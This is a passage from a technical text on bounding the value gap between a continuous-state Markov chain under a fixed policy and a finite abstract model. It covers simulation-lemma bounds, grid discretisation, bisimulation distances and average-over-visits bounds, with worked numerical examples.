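With ρ = 0.05, the span is at most 20 however close γ is to 1. A transition error of 0.001 at γ = 0.999 then contributes at most about 20 to the gap, compared with almost 500 in the leaking example.

Chow and Tsitsiklis (1988), in *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control*, rely on a condition of this kind, which they call accessibility. It requires some set of states that the system reaches in one step with at least a fixed probability, from every state and under every policy. The span then stays below a constant that doesn't depend on the discount factor, and the error of their grid grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) rather than 1/(1 − γ)². They remark that the condition is stronger than necessary. The eight-cell model of the running example fails the one-step version because cells 1 and 3 have no next cell in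 common. But after three steps its distribution over cells no longer depends on the starting cell, and the span of V̂ is only 1.31.

Such a condition helps an analyst decide how many cells to use before building the model. After solving the model, the analyst does not need to verify the condition, because the computed span already reflects it.

### The exact gap

The bounds so far replace each one-step error by the largest one. Without that replacement, the recursion D(s) = δ(s) + γ E[D(s′)] gives the gap exactly. Substituting it into itself again and again, along a run s₀, s₁, s₂, … of the real system, gives

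D(s₀) = E[δ(s₀) + γδ(s₁) + γ²δ(s₂) + …].

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ). Multiplied by 1 − γ, they become the weights of the discounted occupancy, the distribution over states visited from s₀ in which step t counts (1 − γ)γᵗ. The sum is therefore

V(s₀) − V̂(φ(s₀)) = (1/(1 − γ)) × (average of δ(s) over the discounted occupancy from s₀).

This equation is exact. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* derives the simulation lemma this way, expanding the difference into a discounted sum of one-step errors along the true dynamics and only then taking absolute values.

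Taking absolute values discards the signs of the errors, so an overestimate in one state can no longer cancel an underestimate in another. Using the largest error ignores how often the policy visits each state, so a state it never reaches counts as much as one it visits constantly. Finally, the product e_P · span(V̂) equals the error that would result if all the misplaced probability had moved from the best cell to the worst.

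The running example shows the size of the first two losses. Its transitions are exact, so e_P = 0 and δ(x) is the difference between the reward at x and the mean reward of its cell. That difference is at most 1/4 with two cells and 1/16 with eight. Dividing by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives worst-case bounds of 2.5 and 0.625.

With eight cells and a start at x = 0, the first four states of every run lie on the left edge of a cell, where the reward is 1/16 below the cell's mean, so the worst-case bound is exact for these steps. From the fifth state on, the possible positions spread evenly across the cell. The absolute error then averages 1/32, and the signed error halves at every step because errors to the left and right of the midpoint cancel.

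| | Two cells | Eight cells |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Absolute errors averaged over the occupancy from x = 0 | 1.49 | 0.420 |
| True gap at x = 0, the largest anywhere | 0.659 | 0.252 |

If a run starts at a uniformly random point, the signed errors cancel completely, and the true value and the model value both average zero. With eight cells, the averaged absolute errors still give a bound of 0.3125.

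The exact equation is impractical for certification because its right-hand side requires the true one-step errors along true runs, which are unavailable when the dynamics are unknown. Even with known dynamics, computing their average exactly amounts to evaluating the policy on the continuous space, which the finite model was meant to avoid. Sampling can estimate this average, and a proof that the average absolute error is small is still more useful than a proof about the largest error.

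### Grid approximation and smoothness

Calculating a numerical bound requires knowing e_R and e_P. When the dynamics are known, the classical approach is to divide the state space into a regular grid and derive both errors from the smoothness of the system.

*Convergence of discretization procedures in dynamic programming* (Bertsekas, 1975) showed that the solution of the discretised problem converges to that of the continuous one as the grid becomes finer. *Approximations of Dynamic Programs* (Whitt, 1978) gave explicit bounds on how fine the grid has to be for a given accuracy. *An optimal one-way multigrid algorithm for discrete-time stochastic control* (Chow and Tsitsiklis, 1991) addressed how much computation is needed. Its algorithm solves the problem on a coarse grid, uses the result as the starting guess on a finer one, and never returns to a coarser grid. All three papers study optimal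 control, where the action in each state has yet to be chosen. A fixed policy is the special case with only one action available in each state.

The usual smoothness condition is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a quantity can change from one state to another. Suppose that for any two states a distance d apart, the rewards differ by at most K_R · d and the next-state distributions by at most K_P · d in total variation. If no two states in a cell are more than h apart, then e_R ≤ K_R · h, because r̂ is an average of rewards from the same cell, and e_P ≤ K_P · h for the same reason. The worst-case bound becomes

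G ≤ h (K_R + γ · K_P · span(V̂)) / (1 − γ).

Halving the cell width roughly halves the bound, which proves convergence and gives its rate.

The condition is more demanding for a learned policy because, once the policy is fixed, r and P depend on the state through the policy as well as through the environment. A network that switches abruptly from braking to accelerating makes both jump at the switching point, so no finite K_R or K_P exists there. A smooth network may still change its output so steeply that the constants are finite but too large to be useful. The older theory avoids this difficulty because it requires smoothness for each action separately, regardless of how a given policy chooses among them.

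Total variation is also a strict way to measure smoothness. In the running example, two nearby states x and x′ almost never share a next state, so their next-state distributions are almost always at distance 1, however close the states are. The equal cells happen to avoid this problem because halving a cell, or halving it and adding 1/2, always lands inside a single cell. With unequal cells, the image of a cell can straddle a boundary. If the boundary cuts the image in half, the real system moves to just one of the two neighbouring cells, with probability 1/2, while the model gives each of them probability 1/4. The total variation error is then 1/4, and it stays 1/4 however fine the grid is, as long as some cell's image is cut this way. With a fine grid, span(V̂) is close to the true span of 1.82, so the worst-case bound never falls much below 0.9 × 0.25 × 1.82/0.1 = 4.1. Yet the true gap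 goes to zero as the grid gets finer, because neighbouring cells have nearly the same value.

Measuring how far the predicted next state is from the true one, rather than only whether they differ, avoids this problem. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves such a bound for systems without randomness. The bound is the largest distance between the true and predicted next states, multiplied by a factor that depends on the smoothness of the reward, the dynamics and the policy. It also requires γL to be below 1, where L is the most that the dynamics, including the policy's reactions, can stretch the distance between two states in one step. At γ = 0.99, this allows distances to grow by at most about 1 per cent per step. The running example easily satisfies the corresponding condition, because each step halves the distance between two runs that receive the same random digits. Bisimulation distance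 uses the same idea to measure how alike two states are.

### The number of cells and the dimension

The formula for the grid error can be rearranged to give the number of cells needed for a given accuracy. In one example, every state variable runs from 0 to 1, distance is the largest difference in any variable, and K_R = K_P = 1. The rewards lie in a range of length 1, the span is as large as possible, and the tolerance is 1 per cent of the largest possible gap. The cell width then has to be 0.01 × (1 − γ).

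| γ | Intervals per variable | Cells for two variables | Cells for six variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 10⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 10⁸ | 10²⁴ |
| 0.999 | 100,000 | 10¹⁰ | 10³⁰ |

With two variables, the number of cells is manageable at γ = 0.9 but awkward at γ = 0.99. Six variables are infeasible at any of these discount factors, and a simulated walking robot has many more than six. Fast forgetting reduces the number of cells, but not enough to make six variables feasible. If the span is 20 instead of 100 at γ = 0.99, each variable needs about 2,080 intervals instead of 10,000, which still leaves about 8 × 10¹⁹ cells.

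A cleverer method than a regular grid cannot remove this growth in general. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, consider deterministic algorithms that learn about the system by asking for the cost and the transition density at points of their choosing, and count how many questions the hardest smooth problem requires. For n state variables and m action variables, the number grows like

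(1/((1 − γ)² ε))²ⁿ⁺ᵐ,

where ε is the permitted error in the value. When a forgetting condition holds, 1 − γ replaces its square. For a fixed policy, m drops out and the exponent is 2n, because a transition density depends on both a current state and a next state. This matches the grid, whose table of transition probabilities has one entry for each pair of cells. Up to constant factors, the grid therefore needs no more information than any other method of this kind.

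The proof uses an adversary argument. If an algorithm makes too few queries, large parts of the transition density remain unexamined, and an adversary can change the density there by adding tiny pyramids and removing others. The algorithm receives the same answers for the original and changed systems and so returns the same value, even though the true values differ by more than 2ε. When the system need not forget its initial state, the pyramids open a small leak from a region where each step has cost 1 to a region where each step has cost 0 and which the system never leaves. The quadratic dependence on the horizon therefore has the same source as in the leaking-state example. Chow and Tsitsiklis add that the growth is the same when the algorithm only needs a small average error over the state space instead of a small error everywhere.

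This statement applies to the hardest problem in a large class. A particular system may be far easier, as the running example is, and a policy that keeps a robot on a narrow set of trajectories needs cells only near those trajectories. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (2025) derives lower bounds on the number of abstract states from the complexity of a particular system's dynamics and the length of its trajectories. These bounds concern how accurately an abstraction can represent whole trajectories. A model that only has to predict the return accurately can in principle be much smaller, since it may merge very different trajectories that earn the same reward.

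### Errors weighted by visits

Concentrating cells where the policy goes does not tighten the worst-case bound, because one large cell in a region the policy rarely visits determines e_R and e_P for the whole model. Benefiting from this placement requires a different bound.

Biçer and colleagues replace the largest cell width by an average. For a state x, they define a loss L(x) as the expected distance from x to a state drawn from the weighting inside its cell. The error of the finite model is then at most

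(K_R + γ · K_P · c_max/(1 − γ)) × (1/(1 − γ)) × (average of L over the discounted occupancy),

where c_max is the largest cost per step. Because they study optimal control, they have to take the largest such average over all stationary policies, those that apply the same rule at every step. If the policy is fixed, only one average remains. The constants in front are still worst-case constants, with the horizon squared.

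The formula also helps in designing the model. Within each cell, putting all the weight on the coordinate-wise median of the occupancy minimizes the average distance. In one dimension, if the policy visits a cell of width h evenly, the average distance is h/3 to a random point of the cell and h/4 to its midpoint. When the model is learned from recorded runs, the exploring policy determines the weighting, so the average depends on both that policy's long-run visits and the discounted occupancy of the policy under study.

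A bound based on averages weighted by visits also works when the state space is unbounded. Any finite grid on such a space has at least one infinitely large cell, so the worst-case distance is infinite. Biçer and colleagues divide a bounded region evenly and lump everything outside it into one overflow cell. They assume that the system tends to return to the centre, so that the average of the distance from the origin, raised to some power m greater than 1, stays bounded. With M cells and n variables, the error falls in proportion to M to the power −(1 − 1/m)/n. The number of cells needed therefore still grows exponentially with the number of variables. For m = 2, halving the error takes 4ⁿ times as many cells, or 4,096 times as many for six variables, compared with 2⁶ = 64 times as many for a regular grid on a bounded space.

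Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a simulation lemma that doesn't rely on geometry. It applies to models with countably many states and defines e_R and e_P as averages over visited states instead of maxima. The resulting bound is on the average gap over a distribution of starting states, but otherwise has the same form as the worst-case bound. They point out that it tolerates large errors in states that the policy seldom visits. The guarantee holds only for one policy and one distribution of starting states, which is hardly a limitation when certifying a single trained policy.

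Their averages use the visits that the model predicts, whereas the exact equation above uses the visits of the real system. Both are valid, because one can unroll the gap along either the model or the real dynamics. Unrolling along the model pairs the model's visits with V. The analyst can then compute the weights before running the real system, but the errors are multiplied by V, which is unknown, so only a general bound on its range is available. Unrolling along the real dynamics pairs real visits with V̂, which is known, but the visits have to come from the real system. Methods that certify from recorded runs use real visits, usually with averages over the stationary distribution.

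### Fixed numbers of steps

Guarantees for a fixed number of steps sometimes look much better than those for discounted return. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, compute control policies on a grid and bound how much less safe they are on the continuous system. If a policy stays safe for N steps with probability α in the grid model, the probability in reality is at least

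α − N · k · A · Δ,

where k is the Lipschitz constant of the transition density, A is the number of cells times the volume of the largest one, and Δ is the diameter of a cell. The loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, not to its square.

How fast the error grows depends on the quantity being certified, not on the horizon being fixed. A probability lies between 0 and 1 however many steps remain, so its span never exceeds 1 and each step adds at most e_P to the error. For a sum of rewards, the span grows with the number of steps remaining. If the rewards lie in a range of length 1, a transition error with k steps remaining after it can add up to k · e_P, for a total of at most e_P · H(H − 1)/2 over H steps. *Dynamic Treatment on Networks* (2026) states the finite-horizon lemma with the simpler bound H · e_R + H² · e_P. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) has the same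 H² factor for abstractions and proves that the bound covers policies that choose actions from the cell alone, even though the sequence of cells the real system visits is generally not a Markov chain.

Here too, the error can actually grow with the square of the horizon H. Without discounting, the leaking-state example loses 4.79 in return over 100 steps, and the bound e_P · H(H − 1)/2 gives 4.95. Certifying return therefore requires a quadratic term unless the influence of past states fades, while certifying the probability of failure does not.

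A bound that grows linearly can still be too loose to be useful. Schmid and colleagues steer a simulated vehicle across a 10-by-10 square for 15 steps, with grid cells 0.2 wide and random disturbances whose standard deviation is about 0.16 in each direction. These figures make k at least 24, Δ 0.28 and A at most 100. If the whole square counted as safe, the bound would allow a probability to fall by about 10,000, when it can fall by at most 1. The cells are wider than the standard deviation of the disturbance, so two states in the same cell can have quite different futures. Reducing the guaranteed loss to 0.1 by refining the grid alone would require cells about 100,000 times narrower in each direction. Schmid and colleagues estimate the safety of each policy from 1,000 simulated runs.

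## Measuring how alike two states are

A grid groups states by position, which is a poor predictor of how well the policy will do from them. Two positions can be a centimetre apart on either side of a ledge, so that a robot falls from one and not from the other, while positions metres apart on a flat floor may be interchangeable. For certifying a return, two states should count as alike when the policy earns similar rewards from both, now and later. Bisimulation makes this precise, either as a yes-or-no relation or as a distance.

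### Exact bisimulation

A bisimulation groups states so that all states in a group have equal rewards and equal probabilities of moving to each group, which is the earlier condition for an exact finite model. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same group. The idea comes from the theory of concurrent programs. Givan, Dean and Greig extended it to Markov decision processes with rewards, as Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004) recount in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*. In a finite system, the coarsest bisimulation is easy to find by starting with all states in one group, splitting any group whose states differ in reward or in their probability of moving to some group, and repeating until nothing splits.

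On a continuous space, a tiny change in the rewards can completely change which states are bisimilar. If the running example keeps its transitions but every state has reward 0, all states are bisimilar, and a single cell reproduces every value. If the reward is instead 0.000001 × (x − 1/2), no two states have the same reward, so no two are bisimilar, and the smallest exact model is as large as the continuous system. Yet the values of any two states differ by less than 0.000002.

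Bisimilarity is just as sensitive to small differences in transition probabilities. In an example from Ferns and colleagues, state v has a positive reward and the other states have none. Two of the others, s and t, are bisimilar only if they move to v with exactly the same probability, so probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51 rule out bisimilarity just as 0 and 1 would. Ferns and colleagues point out that such numbers usually come from experiments or rough estimates, where exact equality would be a coincidence.

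### A distance for a fixed policy

The bisimulation distance replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number. For a fixed policy, it is the function d that satisfies

d(s, t) = (1 − γ)|r(s) − r(t)| + γ W_d(P(· | s), P(· | t))

for every pair of states. Here W_d is the Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions, with d itself as the cost of moving probability from one state to another. Moving probability between states that behave identically is therefore free, however far apart they lie. The distance is zero exactly when s and t are bisimilar. If the rewards lie in a range of length 1, it never exceeds 1.

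Some papers leave out the factor 1 − γ, which makes every distance 1/(1 − γ) times larger. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the version with the factor bounds differences in value only after rescaling, so constants from different papers are not directly comparable.

The equation has exactly one solution, even though d appears on both sides. Substituting any candidate distance into the right-hand side gives a new candidate. If two candidates differ by at most b on every pair of states, their replacements differ by at most γb. This is because a transport plan, which lists how much probability moves from where to where, moves a total probability of 1, so the average distance moved under the two candidates differs by at most b. The smallest average over all plans then also differs by at most b, and the factor γ reduces this to γb. Repeated substitution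 therefore converges to a single solution, as it does for the Bellman equation. If the first candidate is zero everywhere, the error after n substitutions is at most γⁿ times the range of the rewards.

Continuous spaces also need some regularity for the transport costs to be well defined. In *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2005) assume that rewards are bounded and that, for each action, rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the state. A policy that switches abruptly can break this continuity, just as it can break the Lipschitz condition for grids.

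In the running example the distance has a simple formula. From x the next state is x/2 or x/2 + 1/2, and from y it is y/2 or y/2 + 1/2. The cheapest plan pairs the two lower points and the two upper points, and each pair is |x − y|/2 apart. Trying d(x, y) = k|x − y| gives k = 0.1 + 0.9 × k/2, so k = 0.1/0.55 and

d(x, y) = 0.182|x − y|.

Repeated substitution from zero gives k = 0.1, then 0.145, then 0.165, and so on up to 0.182.

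### Values vary no faster than the distance

The distance is useful for certificates because

|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ d(s, t)/(1 − γ).

The proof follows value iteration from V₀ = 0, where Vₙ is the result of pass n. The inequality holds trivially for V₀. Suppose that it holds for Vₙ, and pair the next states s′ and t′ according to the cheapest transport plan. The difference between the expected values of Vₙ(s′) and Vₙ(t′) is the average of Vₙ(s′) − Vₙ(t′) over these pairs. Its absolute value is at most the average of d(s′, t′)/(1 − γ), which is W_d/(1 − γ). Therefore

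|Vₙ₊₁(s) − Vₙ₊₁(t)| ≤ |r(s) − r(t)| + γ W_d/(1 − γ) = d(s, t)/(1 − γ),

and the inequality carries over to the limit V. In the running example it holds with equality, since 0.182|x − y|/0.1 = |x − y|/0.55, which is exactly the difference between V(x) and V(y).

A result by Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) shows when the bound is tight. In *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, they prove for finite chains that d is a transport cost between whole runs. Run one copy of the system from s and another from t. The copies may share their randomness in any way, as long as each behaves normally on its own and neither depends on the other's future. Such an arrangement is called a coupling. The distance d(s, t) is the smallest value that any coupling can give to

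(1 − γ) × E[ |r(s₀) − r(t₀)| + γ|r(s₁) − r(t₁)| + γ²|r(s₂) − r(t₂)| + … ].

The difference V(s) − V(t) is the same expected sum without the absolute values or the factor 1 − γ. In the running example, two copies that receive the same random digits stay in the same order, so the absolute values do not change the size of the sum. If the copies swap order, positive and negative differences cancel in V(s) − V(t) but add up in the distance.

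Suppose state s yields a reward of 0.45 now and none afterwards, while state t yields only a reward of 0.5 at the next step. At γ = 0.9, both states have the value 0.45. Their distance is 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.09, so the bound allows their values to differ by up to 0.9, twice the value of either state.

Chance can make the discrepancy much larger. Suppose a "steady" state earns 0 forever. A "gamble" state earns 0 at the first step, and after that it earns either 1/2 at every step or −1/2 at every step, with equal probability. Both states have value 0. The steady state is at distance 1/2 from each of the gamble's possible successors, so the distance between steady and gamble is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the bound on the difference between their values is 4.5. With rewards in this range, no two values can differ by more than 10.

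### From a state to its cell

A certificate needs the distance between a state s and its cell φ(s), which belong to different systems. The standard device is the disjoint union, a single large system that contains the continuous states and the cells side by side, with no transitions between the two parts. The definition then applies unchanged:

d(s, c) = (1 − γ)|r(s) − r̂(c)| + γ W_d(P(· | s), P̂(· | c)).

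The transport plan now matches the true next states with the model's next cells, and the value gap at s is at most d(s, φ(s))/(1 − γ).

In *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, Tao, Xu and You (2025) object that the union of two systems is awkward to use in proofs. States from different systems never share a successor, so the total variation distance between their next-state distributions is always 1, even if one system is a near-perfect copy of the other. They instead define the distance directly on pairs with one state from each system, and prove that it still has a form of symmetry and a triangle inequality. This also saves computation, because the number of pairs is the product of the two systems' sizes rather than the square of their sum. For two systems with the same states, they show that the distance between corresponding states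 is at most a worst-case bound of the simulation-lemma type.

In the running example, the optimal coupling feeds the same random digits to the real chain and the model. The real state then always lies in the model's current cell, and the reward difference at each step is the distance from the state to the midpoint of that cell. The bound d(x, φ(x))/(1 − γ) is largest at the starting state x = 0, where it is 1.49 with two cells and 0.420 with eight. These values are the averaged absolute errors from the previous section, and they lie between the true gap and the worst-case bound.

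### Merging states

The distance can also guide the choice of cells before there is a model. Ferns and colleagues pick a few seed states and put every state within a tolerance of a seed into that seed's cluster. For a fixed policy, the resulting error follows from a short argument. Let ε be the largest distance between two states in the same cell, and G the largest value gap. The model's value V̂(c) is the weighted average, over the states t in c, of r(t) + γE[V̂(φ(t′))]. Replacing V̂ by V inside the expectation changes this by at most γG and turns it into the weighted average of V(t) over the cell. Each V(t) is within ε/(1 − γ) of V(s), for any s in the cell. So G ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γG, and

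G ≤ ε/(1 − γ)².

The second factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because the model merges states again at every step. Tao and colleagues obtain a bound of the same form for models in which each cell copies the reward and transitions of one representative state, where ε is the largest distance from any state to its cell's representative. Their constant is half that of earlier work. In the running example, a cell's midpoint can be its representative, because the midpoint has exactly the cell's reward and transition probabilities and no state in the cell is more than half a cell width away.

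| Bound on the largest value gap | Two cells | Eight cells |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between states in a cell | 9.09 | 2.27 |
| Distances to the cell's midpoint | 4.55 | 1.14 |
| Worst-case bound from one-step errors | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Distance from each state to its cell | 1.49 | 0.420 |
| True gap | 0.659 | 0.252 |

Merging bounds are loose here because they apply to any system with the same distances, including systems where the merging error recurs at full size and with the same sign at every step. Measuring the distance to the finished model avoids most of this looseness. Tao and colleagues found the same pattern in random decision processes with 20 states and 5 actions, where they replaced half of the states with representatives. At discount factors from 0.1 to 0.9, measuring distances to the finished model gave clearly tighter bounds than measuring distances within the original system.

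The argument above uses the distance only to limit how much V varies within a cell. If all the states in a cell have the same value, the gap is zero whatever the weighting, even if the states behave quite differently. A model that merges states only because their values are equal would therefore predict the return perfectly. But certifying the return this way is circular, since it requires V, and the model is unreliable for other purposes. If the steady state and the gamble are merged with equal weight, V̂ is still exactly 0, but the model now has probability 1/2 of reaching the state that earns −1/2 forever from their shared cell. The steady state never reaches that state, so a user who checks failure on this model gets a wrong answer. Similarly, the states that earn 0.45 now or 0.5 one step later have equal values only at γ = 0.9, so merging them gives an incorrect return at any other discount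 factor. States at bisimulation distance zero are interchangeable both for checking failure and for computing the return at other discount factors, provided that the rewards or labels used in the distance capture the failure.

### Distances over all actions and distances from labels

The original distance of Ferns and colleagues makes no reference to a policy. It compares two states under each action separately and takes the worst case:

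d(s, t) = maxₐ { (1 − γ)|R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W_d(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) }.

This all-actions distance bounds how much two states can differ in optimal value, the highest value any policy can achieve from a state. It is useful for simplifying a problem before solving it, but it can be too large or too small for certifying a given policy.

An example from Ferns and colleagues' 2005 paper shows how the all-actions distance can be too large. The state x lies between 0 and 1. Action a earns 1 − x and moves to a uniformly random state, while action b earns x and stays put. Under b, any difference between two states lasts forever, so the all-actions distance between states x and y is |x − y|. Under the policy that always takes a, two states differ only in their present reward, so the policy-specific distance is 0.1|x − y| at γ = 0.9. Their values differ by |x − y|. Dividing each distance by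 1 − γ gives a bound on this difference, and the policy-specific bound is exact while the all-actions bound is ten times too large.

The distance between two states can underestimate how much their values differ under a policy, because it assumes that the policy takes the same action in both. Two states with identical rewards and transitions for every action have distance zero, but if the policy brakes in one and accelerates in the other, their values under that policy can differ.

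For reachability, Delgrange and colleagues use a policy-specific distance based on labels such as "unsafe" instead of rewards. The distance is 1 if the labels of s and t differ, and γ W_d(P(· | s), P(· | t)) otherwise. Suppose the system never fails from one state and always fails at step 200 from another. At γ = 0.99, the distance between the two states is 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.134, which is also the difference between their discounted failure values. Delgrange and colleagues note in their 2023 work that a distance of this kind bounds differences in discounted reachability without the factor 1/(1 − γ). The distance does not measure differences in return, because two safe states with the same risk are at distance zero however much their rewards differ.

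| Notion | Two states count as identical if | Quantity it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-specific distance | rewards and futures match under the policy | return of that policy |
| All-actions distance | rewards and futures match under every action | optimal return |
| Label-based distance | labels and futures match under the policy | discounted reachability |
| Equal values | the policy's expected returns match | return of that policy, at one γ |

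### Computing the distance

The policy-specific distance d is harder to compute than the value V it bounds, because d is a function of two states rather than one, and each evaluation of its defining equation requires solving a transport problem whose costs are unknown. For a finite system with N states, Ferns and colleagues estimate on the order of N⁴ log N operations per action in each pass. With 1,000 states and one action, that is about 7 × 10¹² operations per pass, and an accuracy of 0.01 at γ = 0.99 takes 459 passes. Solving directly for V takes on the order of 10⁹ operations in total, so if the distance can be computed on such a system, the return can be too, with far less work.

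A continuous space has infinitely many pairs of states and no finite transport problem to solve. Dividing each of six variables into eight intervals still leaves about 7 × 10¹⁰ ordered pairs of grid cells, and the grid introduces its own error. Ferns and colleagues called their methods for continuous spaces "not satisfactory" in 2005, and Delgrange and colleagues describe the computation as intractable in practice.

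A faster substitute, from Ferns and colleagues' 2004 paper, uses total variation to compare the probabilities of moving to each bisimulation class, so there is no transport problem to solve. It ran 100 to 10,000 times faster in their experiments. But on a 5-by-5 grid world with a high discount factor, it jumped from merging no states to merging all of them as the tolerance increased. In a continuous system without bisimilar states, it can also, like total variation itself, rate two distributions as far apart when one is only slightly displaced from the other.

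A certificate needs only an upper bound on the distance, and any valid coupling provides one. In the running example, sharing the random digits gives a bound without searching for the best coupling. Calo and colleagues' 2024 algorithm, Sinkhorn Value Iteration, searches for a good coupling by repeated small adjustments and rounds its final answer to a valid one. The bound computed exactly from that coupling cannot be below the true distance, so it remains valid, though looser, if the algorithm stops early. The algorithm requires both systems to be finite, with known transition probabilities.

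In *Distances for Markov chains from sample streams*, Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2025) estimate the distance without known probabilities. Their method updates its estimate using one sampled transition from each chain at a time, and they prove how many samples suffice for a given accuracy and confidence. For chains with 1,000 and 100 states, γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01 in the distance, the formula gives about 10¹⁴ transitions, ignoring constant factors, and the resulting error in the value bound is still 0.1. They also tested the method on a simulated pendulum under a trained policy, dividing the continuous state into bins. Among copies of the pendulum with different gravity, the one with the correct gravity came out closest. Both sides of the comparison were binned, so this experiment does not measure the binning error, which a certificate would need. The proven guarantee also does not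 cover the test, because the binned observations are not Markovian.

Newer work uses the distance to build the finite model. Calo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics*, derive a formula for how the distance changes with the model's transition probabilities, and adjust those probabilities step by step to reduce the distance. In one test, they compressed a chain of 25 states, consisting of five blocks of identically behaving states, into a five-state model. The distance fell to nearly zero, and the method recovered the blocks without being given them. Its memory use grows with the square of the product of the chain's and the model's state counts, which limits it to chains of a few hundred states. Larger or continuous spaces would require neural networks in place of tables, and Calo and colleagues say stable updates for that case are hard to derive.

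Several deep-learning methods train networks to approximate bisimulation distances on large problems, but Calo and colleagues point out that these approximations lack the guarantees of the exact distances. A network that underestimates the distance would yield an invalid certificate. For continuous systems with unknown dynamics, Delgrange and colleagues therefore bound the average distance over the visited states by the model's reward and transition losses, without computing the distance itself.

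## Bounds that hold on average over visited states

The worst-case bound depends on a model's largest error anywhere in the state space, which nobody can find in an unknown continuous environment. Recorded runs show errors only where the policy goes. A bound based on these runs has to use errors averaged over visits, and it limits the average value gap over the states that the policy visits in the long run.

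### From largest errors to average errors

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, proved bounds of this kind for models that neural networks learn. Their map φ turns a state, such as the pixels of a video game, into a short list of numbers, and further networks predict the reward and the list for the next state. The paper begins with a worst-case bound, then replaces the largest errors with average errors for three practical reasons. Many parts of a large state space often have no data, as in Montezuma's Revenge, a game that is notoriously hard to explore. A network of limited size may also perform better if it models only part of the space. Finally, gradient descent, the standard training method, works with averages over samples and cannot directly reduce a maximum over all states.

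The averages use the stationary distribution ξ. If the present state has distribution ξ, so does the next one, and therefore every later one. In the running example ξ is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The two losses are

L_R = average over ξ of |r(s) − r̂(φ(s))|

L_P = average over ξ of the distance between P(· | s) and P̂(· | φ(s)), both taken as distributions over model states.

The published definitions compare the system and the model separately for each action and then average over the policy's actions. The resulting losses are at least as large as those obtained by averaging first, because errors for different actions can cancel when averaged. The bound below therefore holds with either version.

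Gelada and colleagues wanted good representations for learning rather than certificates. In their main experiment, they added the two losses to the training objective of an existing game-playing agent, which improved its scores on most of 60 Atari games. Their theory allows random transitions, but in their experiments they treat both the system and the model as deterministic, which reduces the Wasserstein distance in L_P to the distance between two points.

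In 2021, Delgrange and colleagues dropped that restriction and adapted the bounds to finite models. They also added versions for discounted reachability and for the average bisimulation distance between a state and its cell. They set the distance between any two different cells to 1, so their transition loss is an average total variation distance.

### The average value bound

The central result is

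average over ξ of |V(s) − V̂(φ(s))| ≤ (L_R + γ · K · L_P)/(1 − γ),

where K limits how much V̂ can vary. For total variation, K can be span(V̂), the largest value of V̂ minus the smallest. DeepMDP's continuous models use the Wasserstein distance, and K is then the steepest slope of V̂, which is finite under a smoothness condition that Gelada and colleagues themselves call relatively strong. A finite model with all cells at distance 1 meets the condition automatically, and the steepest slope becomes the span.

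The proof starts from the recursion for the signed gap, D(s) = δ(s) + γ E[D(s′)]. The one-step error δ(s) is at most the reward error at s plus γ · span(V̂) times the total variation error at s. Taking absolute values and averaging over states s drawn from ξ gives

E|D(s)| ≤ E|δ(s)| + γ E|D(s′)|.

Stationarity now closes the argument. Because s has distribution ξ, the next state s′ has distribution ξ too, so E|D(s′)| on the right is the same number as E|D(s)| on the left. Moving it across and dividing by 1 − γ gives

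E|D(s)| ≤ E|δ(s)|/(1 − γ) ≤ (L_R + γ · span(V̂) · L_P)/(1 − γ).

With any other weighting of the states, the two sides would average the gap over different distributions, so the terms would not cancel. The exact gap equation gives the same result, because if the initial state is distributed according to ξ, so is every later state, and the discounted occupancy is therefore ξ itself.

In the running example L_P = 0, and the reward error averages a quarter of the cell width. With two cells, L_R is 1/8 and the bound is 0.125/0.1 = 1.25. (This and the other worked numbers below are the author's arithmetic.)

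| | Two cells | Eight cells |
|---|---|---|
| L_R | 0.125 | 0.03125 |
| Bound on the average gap | 1.25 | 0.3125 |
| True average gap | 0.27 | 0.085 |
| Worst-case bound | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| True largest gap | 0.659 | 0.252 |

Averaging halves the bound here because the chain's visits are spread evenly over each cell. The bound is still about four times the true average because it does not account for the signs of the errors. The reduction is much greater for a policy that stays in a small, well-modelled part of a large space.

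### Discounted reachability

For the discounted probability of reaching a set of target states, such as failures, the bound becomes

average gap ≤ γ · L_P/(1 − γ).

The reward loss disappears from the bound because the reward in this problem depends only on whether a state is a target, which φ preserves. K disappears because the values are discounted probabilities, so their span is at most 1. In a target state, the true and modelled values are both 1. From any other state, the one-step error is at most γ times the total variation error, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The average is still over ξ for the ordinary system, in which runs continue after they reach the target.

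This bound has only one factor of the effective horizon, but it is still informative only when the transition loss is very small. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 99 · L_P, which is vacuous once L_P reaches 0.0101, because no two probabilities differ by more than 1. Even with no reward loss, the return bound becomes vacuous at the same L_P if span(V̂) is as large as the range of rewards allows. If the finite model's values vary less, the return bound can stay informative at a larger L_P.

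### What the proof assumes

**Ergodicity.** Delgrange and colleagues assume that under every policy the system settles into a single stationary distribution, whatever its starting state. The derivation requires only a stationary distribution for the policy in question. The bound therefore still holds for the running example, although the example doesn't strictly satisfy their definition of ergodicity. That definition requires a positive probability of getting from any state to any other, and this chain can reach only countably many points from a fixed start.

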